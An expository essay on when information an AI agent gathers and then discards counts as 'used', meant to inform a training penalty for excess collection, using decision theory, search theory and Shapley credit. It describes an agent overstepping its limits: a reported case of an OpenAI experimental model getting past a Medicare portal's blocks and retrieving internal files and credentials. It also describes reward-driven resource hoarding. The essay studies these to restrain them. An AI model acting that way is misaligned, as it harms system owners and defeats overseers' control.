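# Information an AI Agent Gathers and Then Discards: When It Counts as Used

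## Why count information that an agent never acted on

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database connection. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the common design: a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and software carries it out, revising it as results come back. Much of this work is gathering information. A query is any action the agent takes to get information, such as a search, a file read, a database request or a question to a person. A run is the full recorded sequence of queries, answers and actions on one task, and the final action is the answer or act that completes the task.

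Much of the information an agent obtains during a run is discarded, meaning that it neither appears in the agent's final action nor visibly changes it. For example, an agent that has to find one figure may open forty pages and quote two of them. Anyone who wants to penalize agents for taking more information than they need must decide whether discarded information counts as used.

Counting information against an agent that never acted on it makes sense because of how developers train these systems. In training, the agent attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the kinds of action found in high-scoring attempts tend to become more frequent, including ones that nobody meant to encourage. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent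 to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to collect keys, which were originally just a means of opening chests, and where keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. An agent could come to gather information in the same way. If a developer rewards only correct answers, and reading more never lowers the score, nothing in the training discourages the agent from reading everything within reach.

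### Information as a resource for almost any goal

An older argument for watching what agents acquire does not depend on accidents of training. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some things are useful for so many purposes that we can expect capable agents to pursue them whatever their final goals are. Bostrom called these convergent instrumental goals. The usual candidates include survival, money, computing power and information.

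Tarsney gives this argument a mathematical form and defends part of it. The agent's situation is a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. A strategy fixes what the agent does at every choice, and each strategy yields a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. L(A) is the set of all lotteries open to an agent in situation A. If L(B) ⊆ L(A), an agent in A can bring about everything it could in B, and perhaps more, which is one reasonable meaning of having at least as much power. Tarsney proves that in this case, if all an observer knows about an agent is that it has goals and maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes), the agent is at least as likely to choose A as B, and strictly more likely if A offers some lottery that B lacks.

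Information fits this scheme. Suppose the agent must pick one of several actions and can first read an answer at no cost. Reading leaves the same actions available, and the agent can take any of them regardless of the answer, so it keeps every lottery it could have had without reading. Reading therefore never shrinks the set of lotteries, and it may enlarge the set by adding strategies that respond to the answer. Tarsney notes that this result is related to a theorem I. J. Good published in 1966, according to which free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The same reasoning gives rise to the difficulty with discarded information, because the agent gains the ability to respond to an answer even when the answer that arrives calls for no response.

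This defence has limits. Tarsney grants that real information is almost never free and that most real choices open some possibilities while closing others. Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. An agent that is content with most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants better odds of the few good ones, and we can't tell which kind we are dealing with if we don't know its goals. For money, energy and computing power, the argument must also assume, as an idealisation, that the resource helps with any goal. But free information is a fair approximation when an extra query uses almost none of the agent's resources, as with software that has an open network connection and no budget. The remaining burdens fall mainly on other people, such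 as those whose records the agent opens, and the agent considers them only if somebody makes it do so.

Thorstad argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue a resource just because it would help the agent reach its goals, since agents have several goals and do not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even if the robbery were sure to succeed. Arguments for catastrophe require the much stronger claim that agents will pursue resources to the point of disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good support for it. Thorstad adds that language models understand instructions far better than the simple systems in the standard examples. When Thorstad suggested collecting keys and ignoring chests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it immediately rejected the idea.

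A model's reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act halfway through a difficult task. Thorstad's distinction is still sound, and it helps show how few assumptions are needed to support a penalty for excess. People can support such a penalty without believing that a catastrophe is coming. It is enough that agents sometimes take more than their task requires, and there is direct evidence that they do.

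### An agent looking for a public statistic

OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, and apologised. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the central passages. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, without the full safeguards of its public products, on research questions that the model was meant to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, read source code and technical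 system information, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It did not access individual patients' records.

The Australian government's account is similar. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told journalists that the portal had blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, but he was concerned that nobody had asked the agent to go behind the barrier (KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). The government plans to create an AI safety regulator in response (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

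This incident shows that an agent with a modest and harmless goal can pursue information well beyond what the goal needs, though one incident cannot show how often agents do this. Thorstad asks proponents to establish the step from information being useful to agents pursuing it. The incident supports that step on a small scale, but has no bearing on the catastrophic version. It also shows that discarded information can include source code, settings and credentials, which have no place in an answer about spending on skin medicines. But according to OpenAI, the model read the source code and system information to find the figure it was looking for, so a defender could call that reading part of the search.

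### A charge for what the agent does not use

One proposal for restraining such behaviour is to subtract something from the reward for whatever the agent acquired and did not use:

reward = task score − λ × (amount acquired − amount used)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. When the resource is information, the amount subtracted is an unused-information penalty. The rule's advantage is that it doesn't penalize what the task requires. A fixed penalty on every query would also penalize necessary reading, and a list of permitted sources would require someone to predict what each task needs.

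The penalty applies only to excess, meaning information the agent gathers but doesn't use. If the Medicare portal's internal files had contained the spending figure and the agent had quoted it, the figure would have counted as used and the agent would have incurred no penalty for it. Breaking into a system is wrong whether or not the contents are useful, so it needs its own prohibition.

The rule is easy to apply to money. If an agent has 500 dollars to buy a dataset and pays 120, the account still holds 380 dollars, which the agent can return. Rented computers are nearly as simple. If the agent rents ten machines and runs its programs on three, the provider's meter shows seven idle, and the agent can release them. The rule is harder to apply when a prudent operator keeps a spare machine running for a surge in demand that never comes, but the operator can compare the machine's hourly price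 with the cost of an outage. Information usually presents this harder case, for several reasons.

An agent cannot judge information before reading it. The provider of a rented machine lists its speed and memory in advance, but a file's name at best hints at its contents. Answers also include material that the agent didn't ask for. IT-Online describes a separate episode in which an OpenAI model was researching public crime statistics through a public mapping tool of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. The model requested data and website metadata, and the bureau's system also returned application settings and operational logs. Counting every irrelevant answer against an agent partly penalizes it for not knowing something it could learn only by reading the answer.

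The agent also cannot give information back the way it could return money. It can delete its copy of a file, but the text may already be in its context, the running record from which a language model produces each next step, and may influence everything that follows. If the agent has read a password, the owner's only remedy is to change it.

Copying also takes almost no effort and leaves the original in place. An agent that needs one row of a table can often take the whole table just as easily, and the owner will find nothing missing. The Australian government learned of the June breach only after OpenAI sent an email in September, and its inquiry will examine why its own systems failed to notice. It can also be uncertain what was copied. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an Information Age timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, quotes that first email, in which OpenAI's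 security team said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. The company's public statement eighteen days later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. A penalty on the difference between what an agent acquired and what it used requires knowing both, and in this case the developer's account of what the agent had acquired changed.

The main difficulty is that information is often useful even when it leaves the plan unchanged. Consider an agent whose task is to permanently overwrite a company's customer database with a corrected version. The agent first restores the latest backup on a separate machine to see whether it works. It does, and the agent overwrites the database, as it would have done without the check. The result of the check is discarded information by definition, because it changed no step of the plan and nothing from it appears in the final action. Most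 engineers would still call it careless to skip the check, because if the backup had been broken, the agent would have stopped and the company would have kept its records. The value of that protection depends on how often backups fail and how much losing the database would cost.

### Two ways to misjudge a query

People will seldom read runs one at a time to decide whether the answer to each query counts as used. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review that, according to Information Age, covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At that scale, a program or another model must apply a rule, and any such rule can count an unused answer as used or a used answer as unused.

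A rule that counts information as used only if it appears in or visibly changes the final action would penalize an agent for testing the backup, a sensible check that found nothing wrong. In the Australian case, the same rule would penalize the agent for every public page it opened in good faith and found not to contain the spending figure, though opening such pages is part of research. During training these penalties add up, and an agent penalized for each uneventful check may learn to stop checking.

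The opposite error is to excuse mass collection, the gathering of far more than the task needs, because someone has called it a check. Suppose the agent with the customer database also copies the company's entire mail archive to its own workspace, on the grounds that some message might have warned against the change. Almost any document could conceivably contain a sentence that would have altered the plan, so a judge who accepts every conceivable use as a real one will never find that an agent collected too much. OpenAI's explanation that its model read source code while looking for a health statistic may be entirely accurate, but as a general excuse it would cover anything an agent reads on the way to an answer.

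Making the rule stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the judge needs better evidence than the final action. The agent that tested the backup and the agent that copied the mail archive both ended by overwriting the same database. They differ in what their queries might have returned and in whether a narrower query would have worked as well.

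## Calculating what a query was worth before and after its answer

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can be used to compare what two queries might have returned. The calculation requires the actions open to the agent, how good each action would be in each possible state of the world, and how probable the agent considers each state. With these, every query has one value that the agent can calculate before the answer arrives and another that depends on the answer. The backup test that found nothing wrong had a value well above zero before its result and exactly zero after it, so two people can disagree about whether the agent used the test.

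### Before the answer arrives

The value beforehand of a query is the expected gain from making it, averaged over all the answers it might return. Economists call it the ex ante value. The calculation compares an agent that may choose its action after seeing the answer with an agent that must choose without it:

value beforehand = Σ_z P(z) × max_a EU(a | z) − max_a EU(a)

Here z is a possible answer and P(z) is its probability. EU(a) is the expected utility of action a given what the agent knows now, EU(a | z) is its expected utility once the agent has seen z, and max_a means that the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The left-hand term is the average expected utility across the possible answers if the agent sees the answer before choosing the best action. The right-hand term is the expected utility of the best action the agent can choose without seeing the answer.

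Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, call this quantity the expected value of sample information. They had in mind problems such as whether to accept a shipment of parts after inspecting a few. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on information value theory uses the example of a company bidding for a construction contract. If a clairvoyant offered to reveal the lowest rival bid, the company should pay at most the difference between its expected profit from bidding with that knowledge and its expected profit from bidding without it.

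The backup check works the same way. Suppose the backup is sound with probability 0.95. Overwriting the customer database earns 10 if the backup is sound and loses 100 if it is broken, because a failed change would then destroy records that nobody can restore. Holding off earns 0 either way. The units need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer require only that gains and the costs of inquiry share a common scale, and they suggest patients cured or hours of research.

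An agent that skips the check compares 0 for holding off with

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

for overwriting, so it overwrites. An agent with a perfect check overwrites when the backup is sound and holds off when it is broken, and expects

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

The check is therefore worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. All of that value comes from the 5% of cases in which the check prevents a loss of 100. In the other 95%, the agent does what it would have done without the check.

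Since the check is perfect, 5 is also the most that any investigation of this backup can be worth to this agent. Even a longer one could reveal only whether the backup works. The value depends on the failure rate. If only one backup in a thousand were broken, the same check would be worth 0.1. To decide whether to make a query, the agent subtracts the query's cost from its value before the answer is known. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the difference the expected net gain of sampling. A restore test that ties up machines worth 2 is worth running at a failure rate of 5% but not at a rate of one in a thousand.

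### After the answer arrives

The value afterwards (ex post value) is the gain from the one answer that did come back. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, define it as the worth of the action that is now best minus the worth of the action that was best before, with both judged on the new beliefs. If a₀ is the action the agent would have taken without the query, then

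value afterwards of z = max_a EU(a | z) − EU(a₀ | z)

If the check finds the backup sound, overwriting is still best, so the two terms are equal and the value is 0. If the check finds it broken, holding off is now best and worth 0, while overwriting is worth −100, so the value is 100. Frankel and Kamenica interpret this value as the most the agent could have paid for the news without regretting the purchase. An agent that paid 2 for the restore test and found the backup sound would regret paying in this sense, although paying was the right decision.

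Frankel and Kamenica judge the old action by the agent's new beliefs. On their definition no answer ever has a negative value, because the action that is best at the new beliefs cannot do worse at those beliefs than any other action. Comparing what the agent expects now with what it expected before the query would instead give a sound backup a score of 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and a broken one 0 − 4.5 = −4.5. These scores also average to 5, but the agent gains points for good news and loses them for discovering that the database was in danger.

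The two values have a simple relation: averaged over the possible answers, the value afterwards equals the value beforehand. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the proof. Multiply each answer's value afterwards by the answer's probability and add up:

Σ_z P(z) × max_a EU(a | z) − Σ_z P(z) × EU(a₀ | z)

The left-hand sum is the first term of the value beforehand. The right-hand sum averages one fixed action's expected utility over everything the agent might learn, which gives the action's expected utility before the agent learns anything, EU(a₀). Since a₀ was the best action at that point, EU(a₀) equals max_a EU(a), the second term. For the backup, the sum is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.

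So an ex post value of zero is not evidence that the query was poor. The relation also suggests a way to estimate a source's ex ante value without calculating it in advance. Frankel and Kamenica point out that one way is to average the ex post values the source generates. This requires observations of many similar queries, and a single run supplies only one.

### Checks that make mistakes

Few real checks are perfect. Suppose the agent restores a sample of the backup's tables instead of the whole backup. This check raises an alarm for 90% of broken backups, but also for 10% of sound ones, perhaps because the test machine runs out of space.

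An alarm has two possible causes. Either the backup is broken and the check catches it, with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or the backup is sound and the check misfires, with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Alarms therefore occur in 14% of runs, and most of them are false. Given an alarm, the chance of a broken backup is 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%. Overwriting would then have an expected utility of about −25.4, so the agent holds off after an alarm and overwrites otherwise. This makes the check worth 0.14 × 25.4, or about 3.55. The same figure comes from taking the average loss avoided by catching broken backups (0.045 × 100 = 4.5) and subtracting the average gain forgone because of false alarms (0.095 × 10 = 0.95).

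A simpler check tests only whether the backup file has a normal size. Suppose it flags 30% of broken backups and 20% of sound ones. It then raises an alarm in 20.5% of runs, and after an alarm the probability that the backup is broken rises from 5% to about 7.3%. At 7.3%, overwriting still has an expected utility of about 1.95, which is better than holding off. The agent overwrites whether or not the alarm sounds, so the check is worth nothing.

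| Check | Answer | Probability of answer | Chance backup is broken | Best action | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check (worth 5) | Sound | 95% | 0% | Overwrite | 0 |
| | Broken | 5% | 100% | Hold off | 100 |
| Sample restore (worth 3.55) | No alarm | 86% | 0.6% | Overwrite | 0 |
| | Alarm | 14% | 32.1% | Hold off | 25.4 |
| Size check (worth 0) | No alarm | 79.5% | 4.4% | Overwrite | 0 |
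| | Alarm | 20.5% | 7.3% | Overwrite | 0 |

What a check is worth also depends on what the agent has already learned. Suppose the sample restore raised no alarm, and the agent is considering running it again on different tables, with errors independent of the first run's. An alarm this time would cancel the earlier pass and return the chance of a broken backup to 5%, at which the agent still overwrites. The agent would therefore overwrite whatever the result, so the repeat is worth nothing. If the first run had raised an alarm, a pass on the repeat would bring the chance back down to 5% and let the agent overwrite, so the repeat would be worth about 2.9. The same query is worth 3.55 when it is the first check.

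Frankel and Kamenica warn that their measure gives the value of a piece of news in isolation, and that other available information may substitute for it or complement it. Some queries are valuable only in combination with others. They also prove that the expected total value of two pieces of news is the same whichever one the agent reads first, though the value of each piece may depend on the order.

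### Changing a belief without changing a choice

The size check gives the agent information even though its alarm has no value for the decision at hand. After an alarm, the backup is nearly 1.5 times as likely to be broken, and a well-calibrated agent would take that into account when stating its confidence.

The reason is that the decision has a cutoff. Overwriting is the better action as long as the chance of a broken backup is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%, where the expected gain equals the expected loss. Changes in belief below the cutoff don't affect what the agent should do, while each percentage point above it adds 1.1 to the value of the news. Frankel and Kamenica give an example with a cutoff of 50%. News that moves a belief from 49% to 90% is worth a good deal, while news that moves it from 51% to 90% is worth nothing, although the two movements are almost the same size. They also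 show that the ordinary distance between the old and new beliefs does not equal the value of information in any decision problem. A judge who scores a query by how far it shifted the agent's probabilities is therefore not measuring its use.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, turn this into an exact condition. They define the confidence set of the agent's starting belief as all the beliefs at which every action that was best at the start is still best. Information has value if and only if it has some probability of moving the agent's belief outside this set, which means that some possible answer would make a previously best action no longer best. For the backup, the confidence set covers probabilities from 0 to 1 in 11 (about 9%). An alarm from the sample restore moves the belief to 32%, which is outside the set, while either answer from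 the size check leaves it inside.

One of their examples shows how wide a confidence set can be. An agent faces two equally likely states and can choose among three actions. The safe action yields 2 in either state. One risky action yields 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, and the other yields 2.5 in the second state and nothing in the first. The safe action is best as long as the probability of the second state is between one third and four fifths. News that raises that probability from 50% to 75% is therefore worth nothing to the agent, because it would still choose the safe action.

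The condition is worded "a previously best action" because two actions may tie for best. If exactly 1 backup in 11 failed, overwriting and holding off would both have an expected utility of 0. Even the size check would then be worth about 0.9, because the agent would hold off if the check raised an alarm and overwrite otherwise. De Lara and Gossner find that information influences actions most when the agent is indifferent between them, since a small amount is then enough to settle the choice.

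Whether a weak query has any value can therefore depend on numbers that nobody knows precisely. At a failure rate of 5% the size check is worth nothing, but at 7% it is worth 0.24, because an alarm would then raise the chance of a broken backup above the cutoff. A higher failure rate can also reverse which answer matters. If a fifth of all backups were broken, an agent without a check would hold off. A perfect check would then be worth 8, all of it from cases where the backup was sound. Once the answer is in, learning that the backup works is worth 0 to an agent that was going to proceed and 10 to one that was going to stop.

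Some tasks have no cutoff because the final action is itself an estimate, as when an agent has to report the probability that a backup is broken and loses points equal to the square of its error. Frankel and Kamenica show that the value of a piece of news is then the square of the distance it moved the estimate. The size check's alarm, which moves the estimate from 5% to 7.3%, would have a small but positive value of about 0.0005, on a scale where the worst possible error loses 1 point. When an agent writes research reports with stated levels of confidence, changing a belief usually changes the final action too, but an agent that has to either do something or leave it undone can change a belief considerably and still take the same action.

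### "It changed the action" and "it could have changed the action"

A standard for whether information counts as used can be based on either value. If it is based on the query's value after the answer, the agent used the answer if it acted differently because of it. If it is based on the value before the answer, the agent used the answer if the query might have returned something that would have changed its action.

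There are good reasons to ask only whether the action changed. The judge considers only what happened in the run and doesn't have to speculate about answers that never came, and an agent can't earn credit by imagining dangers. Some markets already work this way. Frankel and Kamenica note that many sellers of information base the price on what the information turns out to be. The standard can also be fair to cautious agents. In 1,000 runs with a perfect backup check, about 50 will find a broken backup, and each of those checks is worth 100. The total is 5,000, or 5 a run, which is what the check was worth beforehand. A judge who credits each check with the amount it was worth and averages over enough runs will therefore value the check correctly without assigning a probability to a failure.

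A judge who gives each run a plain yes or no would mark about 950 of the 1,000 checks as unused, even though the agent made the same sensible decision every time. Averaging takes many runs to correct this when the danger is rare. Over 20 runs, there is a 36% chance that no backup is broken and the check never provides any benefit. If one backup in a thousand fails, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 runs is about the same. A change of action also doesn't prove a gain. An agent that overreacted to the size check's alarm and held off would have changed its action because of what it read, but would have lost an expected 1.95 by doing so. The formula for value afterwards avoids this error because it compares best actions, but a judge who only looks for a difference in behaviour does not.

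An agent has to decide whether to make a query before it knows the answer, so it is reasonable to judge that decision by what the answer could have changed, given what the agent knew at the time. Under this standard, two agents that run the same check in the same circumstances get the same verdict, whatever state their backups turn out to be in. The standard is also stricter than it sounds, because anyone defending a query must name an answer that had some probability of arriving and show that it would have made a different action best. The size check fails this test, even though it gives the agent relevant information and raises an alarm in a fifth of all runs.

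The test is also too easy to pass because any probability above zero is enough. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the company's mail archive contains a message proving that the backup is broken. If the agent has not yet tested the backup, reading the whole archive could change its action, so a yes-or-no test must count the archive as used. Yet the archive's value beforehand is only 0.0001, compared with 5 for a perfect backup check. If the agent has already run the perfect check, the archive's value on that question is zero, because it can add nothing about the backup.

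Much of the disagreement between the two standards therefore comes from turning amounts into yes-or-no verdicts. The amounts agree on average, but most prudent checks fail a yes-or-no test of value afterwards, while almost any collection passes one of value beforehand. Value beforehand is the better guide to whether an agent should have made a query, because it concerns the choice the agent actually faced and because its size separates the backup check from the mail archive. Value afterwards is the right measure of what a particular answer contributed. Using value beforehand requires someone to supply the probabilities, which are simple to stipulate for an imaginary backup and hard to estimate for a real agent.

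### Why free information gives an ideal agent no reason to stop

If reading the archive is free, even a value of 0.0001 favours reading it. This follows from Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an ideal agent. Good published the theorem in a three-page note, which Tarsney dates to 1966 and most other writers date to 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less, if both are correct for the evidence they use. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of the answer to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician L. J. Savage.

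The theorem follows in a few lines from the relation between the two values. No answer has a negative value afterwards, and the query's value beforehand is an average of these values, so it cannot be negative either. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxes. A government that can choose the best tax scheme for each state of the country will do at least as well by its own measure as one that must impose a single scheme everywhere, since it could always choose the same scheme for every state. The states stand for the possible answers to a query.

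The gain is only in expectation, so an individual run may turn out worse. In 9.5% of runs the sample restore raises a false alarm, and the agent misses a gain of 10 that it would have had without the test. The theorem also depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. A "free" query must take no time and forgo no other opportunities, as well as cost no money, as Ahmed and Salow stress. The query must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the example of a film in which Costello, who is supposed to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it works. A restore test on a separate machine meets this condition, but one that damaged the only copy of the backup would not. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds the example of a crime novel that is spoiled for a reader who learns the villain's name in advance.

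Skyrms points out a further assumption, that the agent will interpret the answer correctly, choose the best action given that answer, and know in advance that it will do both. An agent that uses the size check but holds off at every alarm breaks this condition. It expects 4.1 with the check and 4.5 without it, so the free information lowers its expected value by 0.4. The answer need not be certain, however. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended Good's result to evidence that only makes a statement more or less probable.

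Under these conditions, an ideal agent never has a reason to refuse a free query. If some answer could change its action, the query has positive value and the agent prefers to make it. Otherwise the value is zero and the agent is indifferent. Good applied the same reasoning to records that a person already holds. On Torsell's reading, the person should keep consulting them until none are left, as long as doing so is practically free. An agent with an open connection to a company's files is in a similar position, and the calculation gives it no reason to stop reading.

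An agent has no point at which to stop gathering information unless each query has a cost, and even a small cost would rule out some queries. If each query cost more than 0.0001 and less than 3.55, an agent that had not yet checked the backup would skip the mail archive and the size check but still run the sample restore.

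## Answers that ruled out alternatives

The backup check that found nothing wrong is an example of a very common kind of query, in which an agent looks for something, doesn't find it and moves on. Most searches consist largely of answers like "not here" or "nothing wrong". A judge can see what these answers contributed only by looking at several of them together. They rarely appear in the final action, so anyone who scores queries one at a time will usually conclude that they contributed nothing.

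### A fault in one of eight files

Suppose a program has a fault in exactly one of eight files, each equally likely, and an agent reads the files in turn until it knows which one to repair. Reading a file always reveals the fault if it is there. If the fault is in the first file the agent needs one read, and if it is in the fifth it needs five. It never needs eight, because after seven empty reads the fault must be in the remaining file. The average number of reads is

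(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 = 4.375

and the average number that find nothing is

(0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7) / 8 = 3.5.

So 80% of the reads come back empty, although no other order of reading the files one by one would be quicker.

An agent reads five files in search of a fault, finds it in the fifth, and repairs it. A judge can apply a deletion test by removing a piece of information from the run and checking whether anything changes. If the judge deletes the read of the third file, which found no fault, the agent still repairs the fifth, because the fault is visible there whatever the third file contains. The same happens if the judge deletes any of the other reads that found no fault, or all four together. By this test, the agent used one of the five reads.

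The empty reads shortened the search. At the start, the agent expects to need 4.375 reads, and after four empty ones it expects to need 2.25 more. An agent that kept no record of its empty reads, and opened a file at random each time until it saw the fault, would need eight reads on average. Keeping the record saves almost half the reads, although the repair is the same either way.

In one run out of eight, the fault is in the last file, and the agent repairs that file without ever opening it. If the judge deletes any of the seven empty reads from that run, two files remain possible, and the agent has to guess or read again. The read of the third file therefore fails the deletion test in one run and passes it in another, depending on where the fault is, which the agent couldn't have known when it opened the file.

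### Search that discards by design

The files were all alike, so their order didn't matter. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) works out the best order when the places to look differ. In its model, which Weitzman called Pandora's problem, a searcher faces several closed boxes. Each contains a reward that the searcher knows only as a probability distribution, and opening a box has a cost. The searcher may stop at any time and keeps only the best reward found so far. The rewards in the other opened boxes are discarded information, in the sense that the searcher paid to see them and took none of them.

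Weitzman gives each box a number z, its reservation value. Leaving aside delays, z is the solution of

c = ∫_z^∞ (x − z) dF(x)

where c is the cost of opening the box, x is the reward and F is its distribution. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the reward exceeds z, counting zero when it falls short. A searcher who already holds a reward of z is therefore indifferent between stopping and opening this one box. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation value first, then the next highest, and to stop as soon as the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

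Weitzman's own example is a firm that can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save the firm either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Without the development times and interest rate that Weitzman includes, the equations are

- alpha: 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z = 70
- omega: 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z = 140

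The firm should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, has the higher average saving and carries less risk. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, because the firm stops if omega succeeds and develops alpha only if it fails. Starting with alpha is worth 75, because neither of its outcomes reaches 140, the saving at which the firm would stop, so it develops omega as well. The difference of 3 comes from the 20% chance that omega succeeds and the firm avoids alpha's cost of 15. Weitzman's figures, which include delays and interest, are closer, at 56.3 and 55.9, but starting with omega is still better.

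Under the best policy, the firm's first project yields nothing four times out of five. Weitzman explains that the only reason to open a box now rather than later is the chance of a reward high enough to end the search. The order doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are, and long shots with high payoffs belong near the beginning. If the firm were charged 20 for every project it developed but did not adopt, the expected value of starting with omega would fall from 78 to 62, and the firm would do slightly better (62.5) by developing only alpha.

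When a search is for a single object, each box holds either nothing or a reward R that is the same for every box. If a box has probability p of holding the object and takes effort c to open, its reservation value is R − c/p, so the searcher should next open the box with the highest ratio of p to c. For example, if one file is twice as likely as each of the others to contain the fault but takes three times as long to read, the searcher should read the others first.

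Weitzman warns that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. If the boxes are related, opening one also teaches the searcher about the others, and Weitzman found no simple rule for that case. The rule also assumes that the searcher must open a box before taking its contents, but the agent in the example repaired the eighth file without opening it. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) studies searches where a box can be taken unopened, and the best order can then depend on what the earlier boxes contained. In both cases, the searcher may still open boxes that turn out to be empty.

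A searcher may also look at options with no intention of taking any of them. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order, can rank those seen so far, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. Only hiring the very best counts as success. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, derives the solution. The employer rejects the first r − 1 applicants whatever their quality, then hires the next one who is better than everyone before. With n applicants, the chance of success is

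((r − 1)/n) × Σ_{j=r}^{n} 1/(j − 1)

The best applicant is in position j with probability 1/n. The employer reaches that applicant without hiring anyone if the best of the earlier j − 1 applicants was among those rejected automatically, which has probability (r − 1)/(j − 1). The chance of success is the product of these two probabilities, summed over j from r to n. For large n, this sum approaches −x ln x, where x is the fraction rejected automatically. It is highest at x = 1/e, or about 37%, and the chance of success is then also about 37%. With a hundred applicants, a random choice would succeed 1% of the time.

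The 37 rejected applicants set the standard for the rest, and almost none of them would pass a deletion test. Only the best of them determines the standard, so removing any one of the other 36 wouldn't change the employer's choice. But the employer has to interview all 37 to find out which is best. The problem suits an agent weighing offers that lapse, such as prices or bookings. Johannes Kepler, whom Ferguson describes interviewing eleven candidates for marriage, tried to go back to the fourth but had waited too long. The problem applies less well to documents, since an agent can usually go back to a page it passed over.

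### Duplicates and shared credit

Deleting one item at a time also undervalues two queries that return the same information. Suppose the agent runs two perfect checks on the backup. If the judge deletes either one, the other still catches a broken backup, so each check scores zero. If the judge deletes both, the agent loses the full 5 that a perfect check is worth.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call pieces of information substitutes if each becomes less valuable the more of the others one has. In their example, a barometer reading is worth less to a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella if the commuter has already looked at the clouds.

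A standard way of sharing credit in such cases is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It considers every order in which the contributions could have arrived, records how much each one added on arrival, and takes the average:

credit of i = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of queries that came before i in a given order, and v is the value of the answers to a set of queries. Whichever backup check comes first adds 5 and the other adds 0, so each gets 2.5. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the total value, equal contributors must get equal credit, an item that never adds anything must get none, and credits for separate tasks must add together.

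Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because n queries form 2ⁿ possible sets, which is more than a million for twenty queries. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies the method to documents that a language model retrieves, and finds exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. Agents require even more computation, since testing a combination can mean running the agent again. *SkillShapley* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by approximation when it scores the separate steps of an agent's instructions.

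Developers therefore take shortcuts, such as going back to deleting one item at a time. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a training method for a planning agent that directs several worker agents. The method starts from the Shapley value, but the full calculation is intractable, so it credits each worker with the reward of the whole run minus the reward of the run without that worker. Two workers who had each run the same perfect check would both get zero, because removing either one would leave the other's check in place.

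*MaxShapley* (2025) uses a different shortcut that handles overlap better. It breaks an answer into key points, scores how well each source supports each point, and counts only the best support for each, so exact Shapley values take little computation. But a source that supports no key point gets no credit. A file in which the agent looked for the fault and didn't find it would normally support nothing in the final answer, so the method is unsuitable for judging whether a source helped rule out alternatives, whatever its merits for paying publishers.

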